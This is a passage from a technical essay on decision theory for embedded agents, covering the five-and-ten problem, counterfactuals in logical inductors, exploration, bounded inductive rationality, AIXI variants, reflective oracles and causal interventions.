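To choose by these prices, the agent needs an expected utility on the supposition that it takes each bill. Garrabrant and colleagues define expectations for any quantity *X* that has a definite value between 0 and 1, even if the reasoner doesn't know that value. On day *n* the expectation is

$$\mathbb{E}_n(X)=\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{P}_n(X>i/n)$$

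If the reasoner is sure on day 10 that *X* is 0.5, the sentences "*X* > 0", "*X* > 0.1" and so on up to "*X* > 0.4" each have price 1 and the other five have price 0. The sum is five tenths, as it should be.

The conditional expectation 𝔼ₙ(*U* | A() = *a*) uses the same sum with conditional prices. The conditional price of φ given ψ is the usual ratio, ℙₙ(φ & ψ)/ℙₙ(ψ). In a market, this ratio is the fair price of a bet on φ that both sides cancel if ψ turns out false. Suppose a share in "A() returns 10" costs 20 cents, and a share in "A() returns 10 and U() returns 10" costs 10 cents. The conditional price of getting $10, given that the agent takes the $10 bill, is then 10/20, or 50 cents. A trader who thinks this too high can sell one share of the joint sentence and buy half a share of "A() returns 10". The sale brings in 10 cents and the purchase costs 10 cents, so the trader pays nothing.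 Three things can then happen:

- The agent takes the $5. Both sentences are false, all the shares are worthless, and the trader neither gains nor loses.
- The agent takes the $10 bill and gets $10. The trader owes a dollar on the joint sentence and collects 50 cents, losing 50 cents.
- The agent takes the $10 bill and gets nothing. The trader owes nothing and collects 50 cents.

The trader has in effect bet at even odds that the $10 bill pays nothing, and the bet is void unless the agent takes that bill.

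When the price of ψ is zero, the ratio is undefined. In that case, Garrabrant and colleagues set the conditional price at 1 for every φ. They do this only for convenience in stating theorems, though they note that the principle of explosion could justify the choice. If an agent applied the convention literally, an action with price zero would get the highest possible expectation, because every term in the sum would be as large as possible. The convention would then act as a chicken rule. The harder case is an action whose price is tiny but positive.

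### A trader that never loses

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, sets up the five-and-ten problem for a logical inductor. On day *n*, the agent Aₙ chooses a bill and its utility Uₙ is the amount divided by 10, so the $5 is worth 0.5 and the $10 is worth 1. The agent takes whichever bill has the higher conditional expectation:

```
A_n():
    if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10): return 5
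    else:                                        return 10
```

Garrabrant shows that, with at least one logical inductor, the agent ends up always taking the $5, when one would hope it would learn to always take the $10.

He builds this inductor much like the original algorithm, except that a single trader starts with most of the wealth. Every day that trader bets that the $5 is worth 0.5 if the agent takes it, and that the $10 is worth 0 if the agent takes it. No other trader has enough money to move the prices much, so the two conditional expectations stay near 0.5 and 0. The agent compares them and takes the $5.

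By the next day, the prover has worked out what the agent did and received. The trader's bets about the $5 were accurate, so it loses nothing on them. Its bets about the $10 were badly wrong, but they are void because the agent did not take the $10. The trader begins the next round as rich as before and repeats the strategy. If the prover needs longer than a day, the strategy still works on days spaced further apart.

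A trader who knows that the $10 is worth 1 can bet against the dominant trader, but those bets are void too, so the better-informed trader never earns the money needed to move the price. Garrabrant therefore describes the obstacle as being that untaken actions are not observable. He sees the spurious counterfactuals of proof-based agents as another form of the same problem, although this agent has not proved anything false or misleading about the $10.

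Provability induction does not rule the example out. "If Aₙ returns 10, then Uₙ is 1" is a theorem for every *n* and is easy to write down, so its price must approach 1, but the agent still takes the $5.

| Sentence | Price |
|---|---|
| The agent takes the $10 | 0.001 |
| It takes the $10 and gets nothing | 0.00099 |
| It takes the $10 and gets $10 | 0.00001 |
| If it takes the $10, it gets $10 | 0.99901 |

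The true conditional in the last row is false only if the agent takes the $10 and gets something else, so its price is 1 − 0.00099, and a trader could make almost no money by buying it. But the conditional expectation of taking the $10 is 0.00001/0.001 = 0.01, while the agent values the $5 at 0.5. As the days pass, the price of taking the $10 can fall towards zero and the price of the true conditional can rise towards 1, while the ratio stays at 0.01. The theorem limits the absolute error, but even a tiny absolute error can be as large as the probability of an unlikely action. The agent with the faulty arm had the same problem, although its faults were real.

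The same arithmetic shows when conditional expectations are reliable. If the price of taking the $10 never fell below, say, 5 cents, the price of taking it and getting nothing would still have to approach zero, so the ratio of the second price to the first would approach the right answer.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence ψ gives another logical inductor, one for the original axioms with ψ added. This result doesn't guarantee good values on the supposition of ψ if ψ is provably false. Once the prover has refuted ψ, no assignment of "true" and "false" agrees with both ψ and the prover's list. A trader's holdings then can't be valued, so no trader counts as exploiting the prices. Explosion here means that any prices satisfy the definition of a logical inductor.

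### Whether the example can be repaired

One commenter on Garrabrant's post notes that proof-based agents with a halting oracle avoid the problem, and suspects that it comes from approximating the ideal agent rather than from the ideal itself.

Eisenstat agrees that proof can fix this particular case. He changes the inductor in two ways. First, its prices must obey the logic of "and", "or" and "not" exactly on each day, whereas an ordinary logical inductor's prices only approach this. Second, every sentence the prover has established must have price exactly 1. In the table above, "if it takes the $10, it gets $10" would then have price 1 instead of 0.99901, so taking the $10 and getting nothing would have price exactly zero. Whatever small probability remains for taking the $10 belongs entirely to the case in which the agent gets $10, so the ratio is 1 and the agent takes the $10.

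This works only because the payoff rule is simple enough that the prover can establish, before the agent acts, what the $10 would bring. Eisenstat explains that logical inductors are meant for decisions in which the agent lacks the computing power to prove such statements and must generalize from experience. The five-and-ten problem only illustrates the difficulty. Suppose Uₙ has to finish a very long calculation before it pays out on the $10. On day *n* the relevant theorem is still far beyond the prover. The inductor can come to believe it by induction, but its price will be slightly below 1, and the dominant trader can exploit that gap. Eisenstat's repair therefore fails in the cases that require learning, because it replaces learned beliefs with proved ones. He expects such cases to need new ideas.

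Another commenter asks whether the dominant trader is a typical failure or an unusual one. Garrabrant proves only that some logical inductor leads the agent to take the $5. With a different distribution of starting wealth, the agent might value the $10 correctly from the start and keep taking it. Eisenstat answers that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to consider the worst case, such as a hostile trader with plenty of money. He expects problems found this way to correspond to real problems in very capable agents, but calls that a difficult question.

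The worst-case objection has some force, since nobody has shown that an inductor with evenly spread wealth would go wrong. But the example depends on an asymmetry that does not require a hostile trader, which weakens the objection. If prices overvalue an action, the agent takes it, the bets settle, and the traders behind the mistake lose money, whereas if prices undervalue an action, the agent does not take it, the bets are cancelled, and nobody loses anything. Trading therefore corrects undue optimism about an action but can leave undue pessimism in place forever. A dominant trader makes the pessimism certain and permanent, which simplifies a proof. But any starting prices that undervalued the $10 enough would go uncorrected because the bets would be cancelled, whether one rich trader or many poor ones had set those prices.

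The same commenter suggests adding new traders at each decision, with enough money to keep the market's probability for every action above some minimum, so that the dominant trader would lose its wealth. Eisenstat replies that the trader would lose nothing, because its bets on the $10 are void whenever the agent takes the $5, whatever probability the market had assigned to the $10. The trader can lose money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10. This is the idea behind epsilon-exploration. Garrabrant considers it as a fix but finds that it has serious problems of its own.

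### What a positive price provides

An agent with logical uncertainty need not derive its output before it acts, so the argument that values for untaken actions are incoherent does not apply to it. As long as the agent assigns a probability above zero to taking the $10, it has a definite value for the $10. The value is also non-trivial. In Garrabrant's example, the agent gives the $10 a single value, near 0.

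A logical inductor's price for a sentence is guaranteed to converge to something above zero only if the theory cannot refute that sentence. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, value this result partly because such a belief is easy to condition on, while conditioning on an extreme one can cause problems. But PA can refute "the agent takes the $10" when the agent takes the $5, so the result does not apply to an untaken action. The price of that action must converge to zero, and the agent has a usable value for the action only because it chooses before the price reaches zero.

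Garrabrant and colleagues did not claim in the original paper that the values are reasonable. Their list of desirable properties for a logically uncertain reasoner includes giving sensible answers to questions about contradictory states of affairs. They show that their algorithm has the first twelve properties on the list, but they say only that this case is "interesting but unclear".

A defender of conditional expectations could argue that they are the right values anyway. *Troll Bridge* raises a problem for that view. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues that an agent is open to a Dutch book if what it expects on the supposition of an action differs from its conditional expectation, but it also accepts that agents who follow conditional expectations do silly things at the bridge. It looks for a way to keep the two quantities equal without treating them as the same thing. Equality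 alone would not help the agent in Garrabrant's example, because the conditional expectation is the bad value.

Training traders directly on predictions about actions may not avoid the problem either. Benson-Tilsen describes such a scheme, which he worked out with Garrabrant and possibly others. Its prices for the action the agent actually takes have the guarantees of a logical inductor. He thinks the scheme is a natural starting point but expects that it "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals", because those guarantees do not cover the prices for actions the agent does not take.

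## Learning the value of actions that are rarely or never taken

In Garrabrant's market example, a rich trader keeps the agent away from the $10 forever, because bets about the $10 are void on every day the agent takes the $5. The obvious cure is to make the agent take the $10 now and then. Under *epsilon-exploration*, an agent takes each action with at least some small probability ε, whatever its estimates are, and otherwise takes the action that looks best:

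```
A_n():
    with probability ε: return 5
    with probability ε: return 10
    otherwise: return the bill with the higher E_n(U_n | A_n = bill)
```

Garrabrant reports that a logical-inductor agent of this kind does come to take the $10 in all but a share ε of rounds, in the sense that the lower density of taking the $5 is at most ε. This means that the running share of rounds in which the agent takes the $5 keeps returning to about ε or less, though it could be higher in between.

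Suppose ε is 1 per cent. A trader that bets that the $10 pays nothing now loses that bet in at least one round in a hundred, so its wealth shrinks. The price of "the agent takes the $10" also stops falling towards zero, which is enough for the conditional expectation to approach the right value.

A deterministic program cannot generate true randomness, so Garrabrant's agent explores using *pseudorandomness*. It runs a fixed calculation whose results look random to anyone without the time to carry it out. The agent's code still determines its output, but the agent cannot predict it.

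Demski and Garrabrant insist that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it could tell that it was not about to explore, it could again be certain of its action, and the earlier problems with proofs and zero probabilities would return. It could also believe that taking the $10 pays $10 on exploration days and nothing on ordinary days. Exploration would never refute that belief, because all the evidence about the $10 would come from exploration days. They suggest that the agent could keep exploration unpredictable by switching to another action whenever it becomes too confident of what it will do.

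In 1975 Reinhard Selten introduced an idea similar to exploration into game theory. He proposed testing an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) by supposing that players sometimes make mistakes, called trembles, so that every move has at least a small probability. An equilibrium passes if it is the limit of equilibria of games with trembles as the probability of trembling goes to zero. Selten wanted to give sensible values to moves at points in a game that perfect players would never reach. His trembles are hypothetical and assumed to be independent of everything else in the game. An exploring agent, however, actually makes the move, and whether its reasons for doing so are independent of the result depends on its environment.

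### Ruin, and the trouble with surprise

An agent that explores by taking a disastrous action with probability ε at each decision will eventually take it. If ε is 0.001, the probability of at least one disaster in a thousand decisions is about 63 per cent. A smaller ε delays the disaster but also slows learning about actions that are harmless and good.

Garrabrant thinks a larger problem is that an action's results may depend on why an exploring agent takes it. The agent may take it because it has the highest expected utility or because the exploration clause fired. These two routes take different amounts of computing time and, more importantly, other agents may be able to predict one but not the other.

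Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent applying for a job as a security guard in a world where everybody explores. The interviewer wants someone with too much integrity to steal, even when they could get away with it, and she is an excellent judge of character or can read the applicant's source code. Theft may pay very well as an exploratory action, because the interviewer may be unable to foresee it or may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly. As a settled habit, theft is a bad idea, because she would see that the applicant is unreliable. The agent's data accurately show what happens when it steals by surprise, but not what happens to an agent that steals on purpose, which is what it needed to know.

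One might hope that the agent would find this out once it started stealing as a matter of course. Garrabrant has a variant of the five-and-ten problem in which it never finds out. The agent gets a reward for taking the $10, but a much bigger one for being *predicted* to take the $5. The predictor is the agent's own logical inductor, so it knows exactly what the agent knows. With weights chosen for illustration, the payoff in dollars is

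$$U_n=A_n+100\times\mathbb{P}_n(A_n=5)$$

The price ℙₙ(Aₙ = 5) is a number the agent can look up before it acts, and it is the same number whichever bill the agent then takes. Conditioning on the action therefore leaves it alone, and

$$\mathbb{E}_n(U_n\mid A_n=a)\approx a+100\times\mathbb{P}_n(A_n=5)$$

The $10 always comes out $5 ahead. With ε at 1 per cent for each bill, the payoffs are:

| What the agent usually does | Price of "it takes the $5" | Payoff for the $5 | Payoff for the $10 |
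|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the $5 | 0.99 | 104 | 109 |
| Takes the $10 | 0.01 | 6 | 11 |

An agent that habitually takes the $5 gets $104 on an ordinary day. When it explores by taking the $10, it gets $109, so it learns that the $10 is better and changes its habit. The market price of "it takes the $5" falls in response, and the agent ends up with $11 a day. Exploring by taking the $5 now yields only $6, which confirms that the $10 is better. Every entry in the table is correct, but the agent compares entries only within a row, where its habit is fixed. The $93 loss comes from the change of habit, and no single exploratory action moves the agent from one row to the other.

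The same thing happens in a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Garrabrant considers an exploring agent that plays against an opponent of similar power that is trying to imitate it. If the agent starts out cooperating, its random defections are unrelated to the opponent's predictions, so they do better than cooperating, and the agent learns to defect. The opponent gradually learns to expect this and defects too. To the agent, the opponent's change of behaviour looks independent of its own action.

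A much more powerful predictor that could foresee exploration would remove this problem. The agent would earn the large reward when it explored by taking the $5 but not when it explored by taking the $10, so it would learn to take the $5. But exploration has to be unpredictable to the agent, so a predictor that knows no more than the agent can't foresee it either. Exploration is misleading here because of the same unpredictability that makes it informative in the original five-and-ten problem.

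Even with a powerful predictor, a learning agent can fail to find the best policy if it knows something the predictor doesn't. In another example from Garrabrant, the agent sees a random bit, hidden from the predictor, before choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It always keeps the bill it takes. If the bit is 1, it also gets a large reward, provided the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. The best policy is to take the $10 on a 1 and the $5 on a 0, which gives up $5 half the time to get the reward the other half. A learning agent takes the $10 in both cases instead, because on a 0 only the bills are at stake, and on a 1 its choice can't change how it behaves on a 0. Garrabrant compares this to keeping a secret. Someone with nothing to hide may do well to refuse to answer anyway, so that her refusal reveals nothing when she does have something to hide.

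### Agents that value only the option they take

Exploration is meant to give untaken actions accurate values. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) does not require the agent to have such values. The agent faces an endless series of decision problems, each a finite set of options. In round *t* it picks one option and states a single number *e*ₜ, its estimate of the reward it will get. It then receives a reward *r*ₜ between 0 and 1. The theory does not define rewards for the options the agent did not pick.

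They leave those rewards undefined because of a problem they call the Simplified Adversarial Offer. Option *a*₀ pays ½ for certain. Option *a*₁ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses *a*₀ on this very problem, and 0 if it does not. Suppose a deterministic agent knows every logical truth, and so knows what each option is worth. If it is going to choose *a*₀, then *a*₁ is worth 1, so it should choose *a*₁. If it is going to choose *a*₁, then *a*₁ is worth 0, so it should choose *a*₀. No such agent can follow the standard theory. Yet no agent ever receives the 1, since *a*₁ is worth that much only when the agent chooses *a*₀, so in practice *a*₀ pays ½ and *a*₁ pays nothing.

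The agent learns from *hypotheses*, which are programs that each recommend an option in every round and promise a reward *p*ₜ for taking it. The agent *rejects* a hypothesis in any round where the promised reward exceeds the agent's own estimate. Two conditions define a *boundedly rational inductive agent*.

**No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average:

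$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\ \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r_t)\right)=0$$

**Coverage.** For every hypothesis in some chosen class, the agent must either reject it in only finitely many rounds or have tested it and found it wanting. A test is a round in which the agent takes the recommended option. Over a set *M* of tests, the record of the hypothesis up to round *T* is

$$\sum_{t\in M,\ t\le T}(r_t-p_t)$$

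To keep rejecting the hypothesis forever, an agent must have a set of tests on which this record, measured at the rounds of rejection, falls without limit. Each test can lower the record by at most 1, so the agent must test a hypothesis it keeps rejecting infinitely often.

Together, the two conditions force the agent to take the $10. Either alone is too weak, because an agent could avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, or avoid rejecting any hypothesis by always estimating 1. Let the reward be the amount divided by 10, and consider the hypothesis that recommends taking the $10 and predicts a reward of 1. An agent that kept taking the $5 and estimating 0.5 would be rejecting this hypothesis in every round, so it would have to test it. Every test would give exactly the predicted reward, so the hypothesis's record would stay at 0 and the agent would have no grounds for rejecting it.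 The agent's estimate must therefore be 1 in all but finitely many rounds. Since it may not overestimate, its average reward must approach 1, which requires taking the $10 in nearly every round.

A hypothesis in this scheme can recommend an option and promise something for it, but it cannot bet against an option, so Garrabrant's rich trader has no counterpart. "The $10 pays nothing" amounts to a recommendation with a promise of 0, which cannot outbid anything. In a market of conditional bets, pessimism about an action keeps the action from being taken, so the pessimism goes untested. In this scheme, an optimistic hypothesis about a neglected action gets tested until it proves right or builds up a bad record.

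### How the auction works

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one. In each round, the hypotheses compete in an auction, where each bids its promise, or its whole wealth if that is less. The highest bidder determines what the agent does, pays its bid and collects the reward. Its bid becomes the agent's estimate. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(*n*·*i*²) in round *n* for hypothesis number *i* on the list. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time, so none is permanently excluded.

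Three hypotheses are enough to see the effect:

1. Take the $5, which will pay 0.5.
2. Take the $10, which will pay 1.
3. Take the $5, which will pay 1.

The hypotheses start with no money. If ties in the first round go to hypothesis 1, it then has enough to bid 0.5 in every later round, and at first it wins. Hypothesis 2 saves its allowance. By round 5 it has about 0.52, outbids hypothesis 1, and has the agent take the $10. It pays 0.52 and collects 1, so it has enough to bid 1 in every later round, and it recovers each bid.

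Hypothesis 3's promise is false, but the agent must still test it. Its allowances add up until about round 4,550, when it can match the bid of 1. If the tie is broken in its favor, the agent takes the $5, and hypothesis 3 pays 1 and gets back 0.5. It then has to rebuild its balance, and because the allowances keep shrinking, it can't match the bid again until about round 410,000. Exploration never stops, but it becomes so rare that the average loss per round approaches zero. An agent with a fixed ε would keep losing money to exploration at the same rate forever.

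This does not remove the danger of ruin. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a high reward for a disastrous action, the agent must take that action infinitely often. This is not a problem within the theory because every reward is between 0 and 1 and the agent's goal is to maximize only the current round's reward, whatever the effect on later rounds.

The promises are essential because they let the learner compare each reward with what a hypothesis promised for that particular table. A simpler learner that tried out policies and followed whichever had the higher average reward could be misled. If it happened to try "take the larger bill" at tables with a $1 and a $2, and "take the smaller bill" at tables with a $50 and a $100, taking the smaller bill would look better. Random testing would remove this bias, but Oesterheld and colleagues show that any deterministic way of scheduling the tests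 is biased on some series of problems.

### What these agents achieve

The main theorems say what an agent earns if it covers every hypothesis that a program can compute within some time limit:

- **Guarantees.** If in each round the agent can efficiently identify an option that pays at least *L*ₜ when taken, then its average reward in the long run is at least the average of the *L*ₜ. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer it therefore settles on *a*₀ and gets ½.
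- **Unpredictable payoffs.** Suppose an option's payoffs are fixed by calculation but look random, with known averages, to anyone with the agent's computing power. Then the agent earns at least those averages. Offered a choice between a distant binary digit of π and a sure payment of 0.6, it learns to take the 0.6, provided that such digits really are as hard to predict as they seem.
- **Games.** Two such agents playing each other can converge arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each more than it could secure against a hostile opponent using fixed moves. This includes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, though the theorem does not say that they will cooperate.

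Such an agent must be slightly slower than the hypotheses it covers. Otherwise, some hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different action, and promise a reward of 1 without the agent ever testing it.

The theorem about guarantees also determines what the agent learns to do in *Newcomb's problem*. Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts a large sum in a closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves the box empty. A second box always holds a small sum. If the predictor is reliable, taking only the closed box guarantees the large sum, so the agent learns to do that. Oesterheld and colleagues note that, on such problems, their agents generally choose what evidential decision theory recommends.

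However, they do no better than the exploring agent on Garrabrant's variant if the problem description includes the market's prediction. A hypothesis can then promise exactly 10 + 100 × ℙₙ(Aₙ = 5) for taking the $10 (scaled to fit between 0 and 1), and the agent will always receive that amount when it does. By the theorem about guarantees, the agent must earn at least that much on average, which means taking the $10 nearly always. The price of "it takes the $5" then falls towards zero, and the agent gets about $10 a round, whereas it would get about $105 if it habitually took the $5. The agent has a reason to change its habits when a predictor who foresees each individual choice fills a closed box, but not when it can read the prediction in advance.

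Oesterheld and colleagues could have required their agents to randomize. An agent with a source of randomness that the environment cannot foresee can keep its *regret* low, where regret is the difference between what the agent got and what the best alternative would have paid. They reject low regret as a test of rationality, because it scores an agent by the value of actions it did not take. In their example, *p* is the probability that the agent chooses *a*₁. That option pays ¼ + *p*/2, and *a*₂ pays *p*/4 more. The agent's expected reward and regret are

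$$\text{reward}=\frac14+\frac p2+\frac{(1-p)\,p}{4},\qquad \text{regret}=\frac{p^2}{4}$$

Always choosing *a*₁ gives a reward of ¾ and a regret of ¼, while always choosing *a*₂ gives a reward of ¼ and no regret. An agent that minimized regret would therefore choose *a*₂, giving up two thirds of its reward just to make the alternative worth less.

An agent that takes the $10 does not assign a value to the $5. Hypotheses that recommend the $5 each promise a reward for taking it, but they may promise different amounts, and the agent endorses none of them. The agent still chooses by comparison, since the highest bid wins, but the bids are offers to act, and only the accepted one has to be accurate. On this account, choosing does not require a value for every option. The drawback is that the theory does not constrain any single choice, so an agent may choose foolishly in any one decision, or in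 its first million, and still satisfy the definition.

### Universal learners that predict their own actions

Other researchers keep values for all actions and ask whether an agent with an extremely broad range of hypotheses could learn them. They start from Hutter's AIXI, which considers every environment that a program could compute, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI's actions enter each candidate environment as inputs from outside, like Alexei's in his video game, so it can evaluate actions it doesn't take.

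In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Hutter study *joint AIXI*, which removes this separation in the most direct way. It treats its own actions and what it perceives as one long sequence, and looks for simple programs that would generate the whole of it. To value an action *a* after a history *h*, it conditions on *a*:

$$\xi(e\mid h,a)=\sum_i w_i(h,a)\,\nu_i(e\mid h,a),\qquad w_i(h,a)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h,a)}{\xi(h,a)}$$

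Here *e* is the next percept (an observation together with a reward), each νᵢ is a hypothesis about the whole sequence, and *w*ᵢ is its initial weight. When joint AIXI conditions on taking *a*, hypotheses that gave *a* a high probability gain weight, so the action counts as evidence about the world.

In Wyeth and Hutter's test environment, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. Apart from the size of the numbers, this is the program U() of the five-and-ten problem. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's model never learns to predict reliably that the reward will equal the action. The probability it assigns to the whole run of correct rewards shrinks to zero, while AIXI's ordinary model keeps that probability above some fixed positive number. No program could compute any of these problematic action sequences.

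Some of the programs behind the model stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Rescaling them at each step so that they add up to 1 enables the model to learn every deterministic environment. For any sequence of actions, the probability it gives to the percept that actually comes next approaches 1. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments that involve chance, but leave the question open.

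The failure theorem lets an adversary pick the actions, whereas joint AIXI would pick its own and might never produce a sequence that causes the failure. The paper leaves open whether joint AIXI behaves well in reasonable environments. The positive result covers only the percepts that follow actions the agent takes. If joint AIXI stops taking the $10 after a few rounds, that result does not constrain what it expects to get from taking the $10.

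*Self-AIXI*, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, also predicts its own actions, but with a separate model. It uses one mixture of hypotheses, ξ, for environments and another, ζ, for the policies it might be following. It values each action by the reward expected if it takes that action now and then behaves as ζ predicts, and it takes the action with the highest value instead of planning far ahead. As the agent improves, ζ comes to predict the improvements, and under suitable assumptions the agent's behaviour converges to that of full planning.

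Self-AIXI can be certain that it won't take the $10 and still assign a value to taking it. Only percepts update its environment model, so it never divides by the probability of its own action. However, this works because the model leaves out Self-AIXI itself. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) adds that Self-AIXI must still explore enough to gather correct data about the world, so neglected actions remain a problem.

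### Oracles for programs that contradict themselves

The convergence result for Self-AIXI requires the agent's actual policy to be among the policies it considers possible. A learner has a *grain of truth* if its hypotheses include the truth. This is hard to arrange for agents that predict themselves or each other, because adding an agent's policy to its hypotheses changes its predictions and therefore its policy, and the new policy may not be among the hypotheses. Catt and colleagues did not show that the condition could be met. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) shows how to meet it with *reflective oracles*, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015.

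A reflective oracle can answer questions about programs that consult the oracle itself, whereas an ordinary halting oracle can only answer questions about ordinary programs. Each question is whether a given program with access to the oracle outputs 1 with probability greater than some number *q*. The oracle must return yes if the probability is greater than *q* and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly *q*, it may answer at random.

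That last permission prevents paradox. A program might ask the oracle whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than ½, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If its probability of outputting 1 were above ½, the oracle would have to answer yes, and the program would always output 0. If it were below ½, the oracle would answer no, and the program would always output 1. The only consistent probability is exactly ½, with the oracle answering yes half the time. Logical inductors handle such a program in much the same way, with the price settling at the point where the program changes its behaviour.

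An agent with access to a reflective oracle can consider its own policy and environments that contain other agents as powerful as itself. Some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though nobody can tell when it has settled. Wyeth and Hutter think well of the version of AIXI built on these oracles, but they see its continued assumption of unlimited computing power as its main weakness.

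*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines this machinery with a single model of agent and world. The agent's hypotheses are *universes*, which specify both its actions and its percepts, and it updates on both. It can therefore treat its own choice as evidence about similar agents. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, for example, it can recognize that cooperating is a sign that the copy cooperates. The paper proves that the agent's predictions about itself and its surroundings converge to the truth if the mixture of universes contains the true one. It also constructs such mixtures, using reflective oracles and a new alternative to them.

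Since the agent values actions by conditional probability, it has to avoid dividing by zero. The paper therefore requires a *grain of uncertainty*, which means that the mixture must assign positive probability to every possible history followed by any action. One way to satisfy this is to include a universe in which everything happens at random.

That gives the untaken action a defined value, but the value may not be reasonable. In an invented example, the agent considers only two universes. In the orderly one, which has a weight of 99 per cent, the agent always takes the $5 bill and receives $5. In the random one, it takes either the $5 or the $10 bill with equal probability and receives nothing, $1, $5 or $10, also with equal probability. If the agent supposes that it takes the $10 bill, it rules out the orderly universe, where it never does so. Only the random universe is left, and the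 average payment there is $4. The $5 bill is worth almost $5, so the agent takes it.

The agent would receive $10 if it took the $10 bill. But it takes the $5 bill and receives $5 every time, as the orderly universe specifies. The true course of events is among its hypotheses, every history has a positive probability, and its predictions converge to the truth. A richer mixture would also contain universes in which the agent takes the $10 bill and gets $10, and the agent's estimate of that bill's value would then depend on how much weight these universes had relative to the random ones. The convergence theorem does not determine that estimate, because it covers only the actions the agent takes. In repeated games, such agents reach what the paper calls a *subjective* embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can include an untested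 and mistaken one about the bill it never takes.

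## Changing the output of the algorithm in a model

An agent that conditions on taking the $10 treats the action as evidence about the rest of the world, and that evidence can make taking the bill look bad even when it is a good choice. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent values an action by what it would cause and ignores what it reveals about its own causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl expressed this idea in a form that a program could follow.

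Pearl's method needs a *causal graph*, a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Each node has a rule that gives its value, or the probabilities of its values, from the nodes that point to it. To suppose that the agent takes action *a*, one deletes the arrows into the action node, sets that node to *a*, and recalculates everything downstream by the same rules. All other variables keep the probabilities they had. This operation is an *intervention*, written do(*a*). Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, state the resulting decision rule as

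$$\mathrm{CDT}(P,G,x)=\underset{a}{\mathrm{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V\mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{Act}=a),\ \mathrm{Obs}=x\big)$$

where *P* is the agent's probabilities, *G* the graph, *x* what the agent has observed and *V* the utility.

In the example of the agent with the faulty arm, the fault has one arrow to the action, because it swings the arm to the $10 bill, and another to the payoff, because it loses the money. Conditioning on taking the $10 made the fault 90 per cent likely, so the bill was worth only 1. An intervention deletes the arrow from the fault to the action, so the fault keeps its original probability of 0.0000009. The bill is then worth 10 × (1 − 0.0000009), or 9.999991, and the agent takes it.

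Yudkowsky and Soares get the same result in their own cosmic-ray case. If somebody tells a causal agent that it takes the better of two bills only when a cosmic ray has struck it, the agent takes that bill anyway, and the warning is false.

Changing the algorithm's output in a model doesn't require dividing by the probability of the action, so an agent that is certain what it will do can still evaluate the alternatives. In the five-and-ten problem, the graph has an arrow from A() to U() and the rule "U() returns what A() returns". Setting A() to 10 makes U() return 10, and setting it to 5 makes U() return 5. Both values are defined, non-trivial and reasonable, even if the agent is certain it will take the $5.

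But the rule at U() already included the value of the untaken bill before anyone intervened. Suppose an agent has only ever taken the $5. A graph whose rule assigns the $10 a payoff of 0 fits the agent's experience just as well, and the same intervention on that graph gives the $10 a value of 0. Pearl's method extracts a value for an untaken action from a model that already contains one, so the result depends heavily on where the model comes from.

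### Treating the action as one node

The method also assumes that the agent's action is a single node. Soares and Fallenstein object that an accurate enough description of a machine has no such node, only many transistors whose joint behaviour amounts to an action. Somebody has to choose which transistors to include, which is harder if the agent runs on several machines at once.

Replacing an agent's transistors with a single node in the model can also lose information. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an agent that might overheat, where some actions take more computation than others. The model leaves out the parts that get hot, so it may miss a real disadvantage of choosing one action over another. They think it plausible that graphs could handle such cases, but say it is not yet obvious how.

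### Which node to set

A prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic programs raises a different difficulty. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Neither program's move causes the other's, so an intervention on one program's move leaves the other's alone. If *p* is the probability that the opponent cooperates, the values are

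$$V(\text{cooperate})=2p+0(1-p)=2p,\qquad V(\text{defect})=3p+1(1-p)=2p+1$$

Defecting is better by 1 whatever *p* is. But the calculation includes cases in which one program cooperates and the other defects, which can't happen when the programs are identical.

Soares and Fallenstein describe an alternative that Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky arrived at independently. The agent changes the output of the algorithm that both machines run, rather than what one machine physically does. This requires a *logical graph*, which has nodes for the outputs of algorithms as well as for physical events. The node for A() has arrows to both players' moves. Setting it to "cooperate" gives 2 and setting it to "defect" gives 1, so the agent cooperates.

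The opponent need not be a perfect copy. Soares and Fallenstein consider one that does what the agent does 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. In the logical graph, the opponent's move now has two parents, the node for A() and a source of randomness. Setting A() gives

$$V(\text{cooperate})=0.8\times2+0.2\times0=1.6,\qquad V(\text{defect})=0.8\times1+0.2\times3=1.4$$

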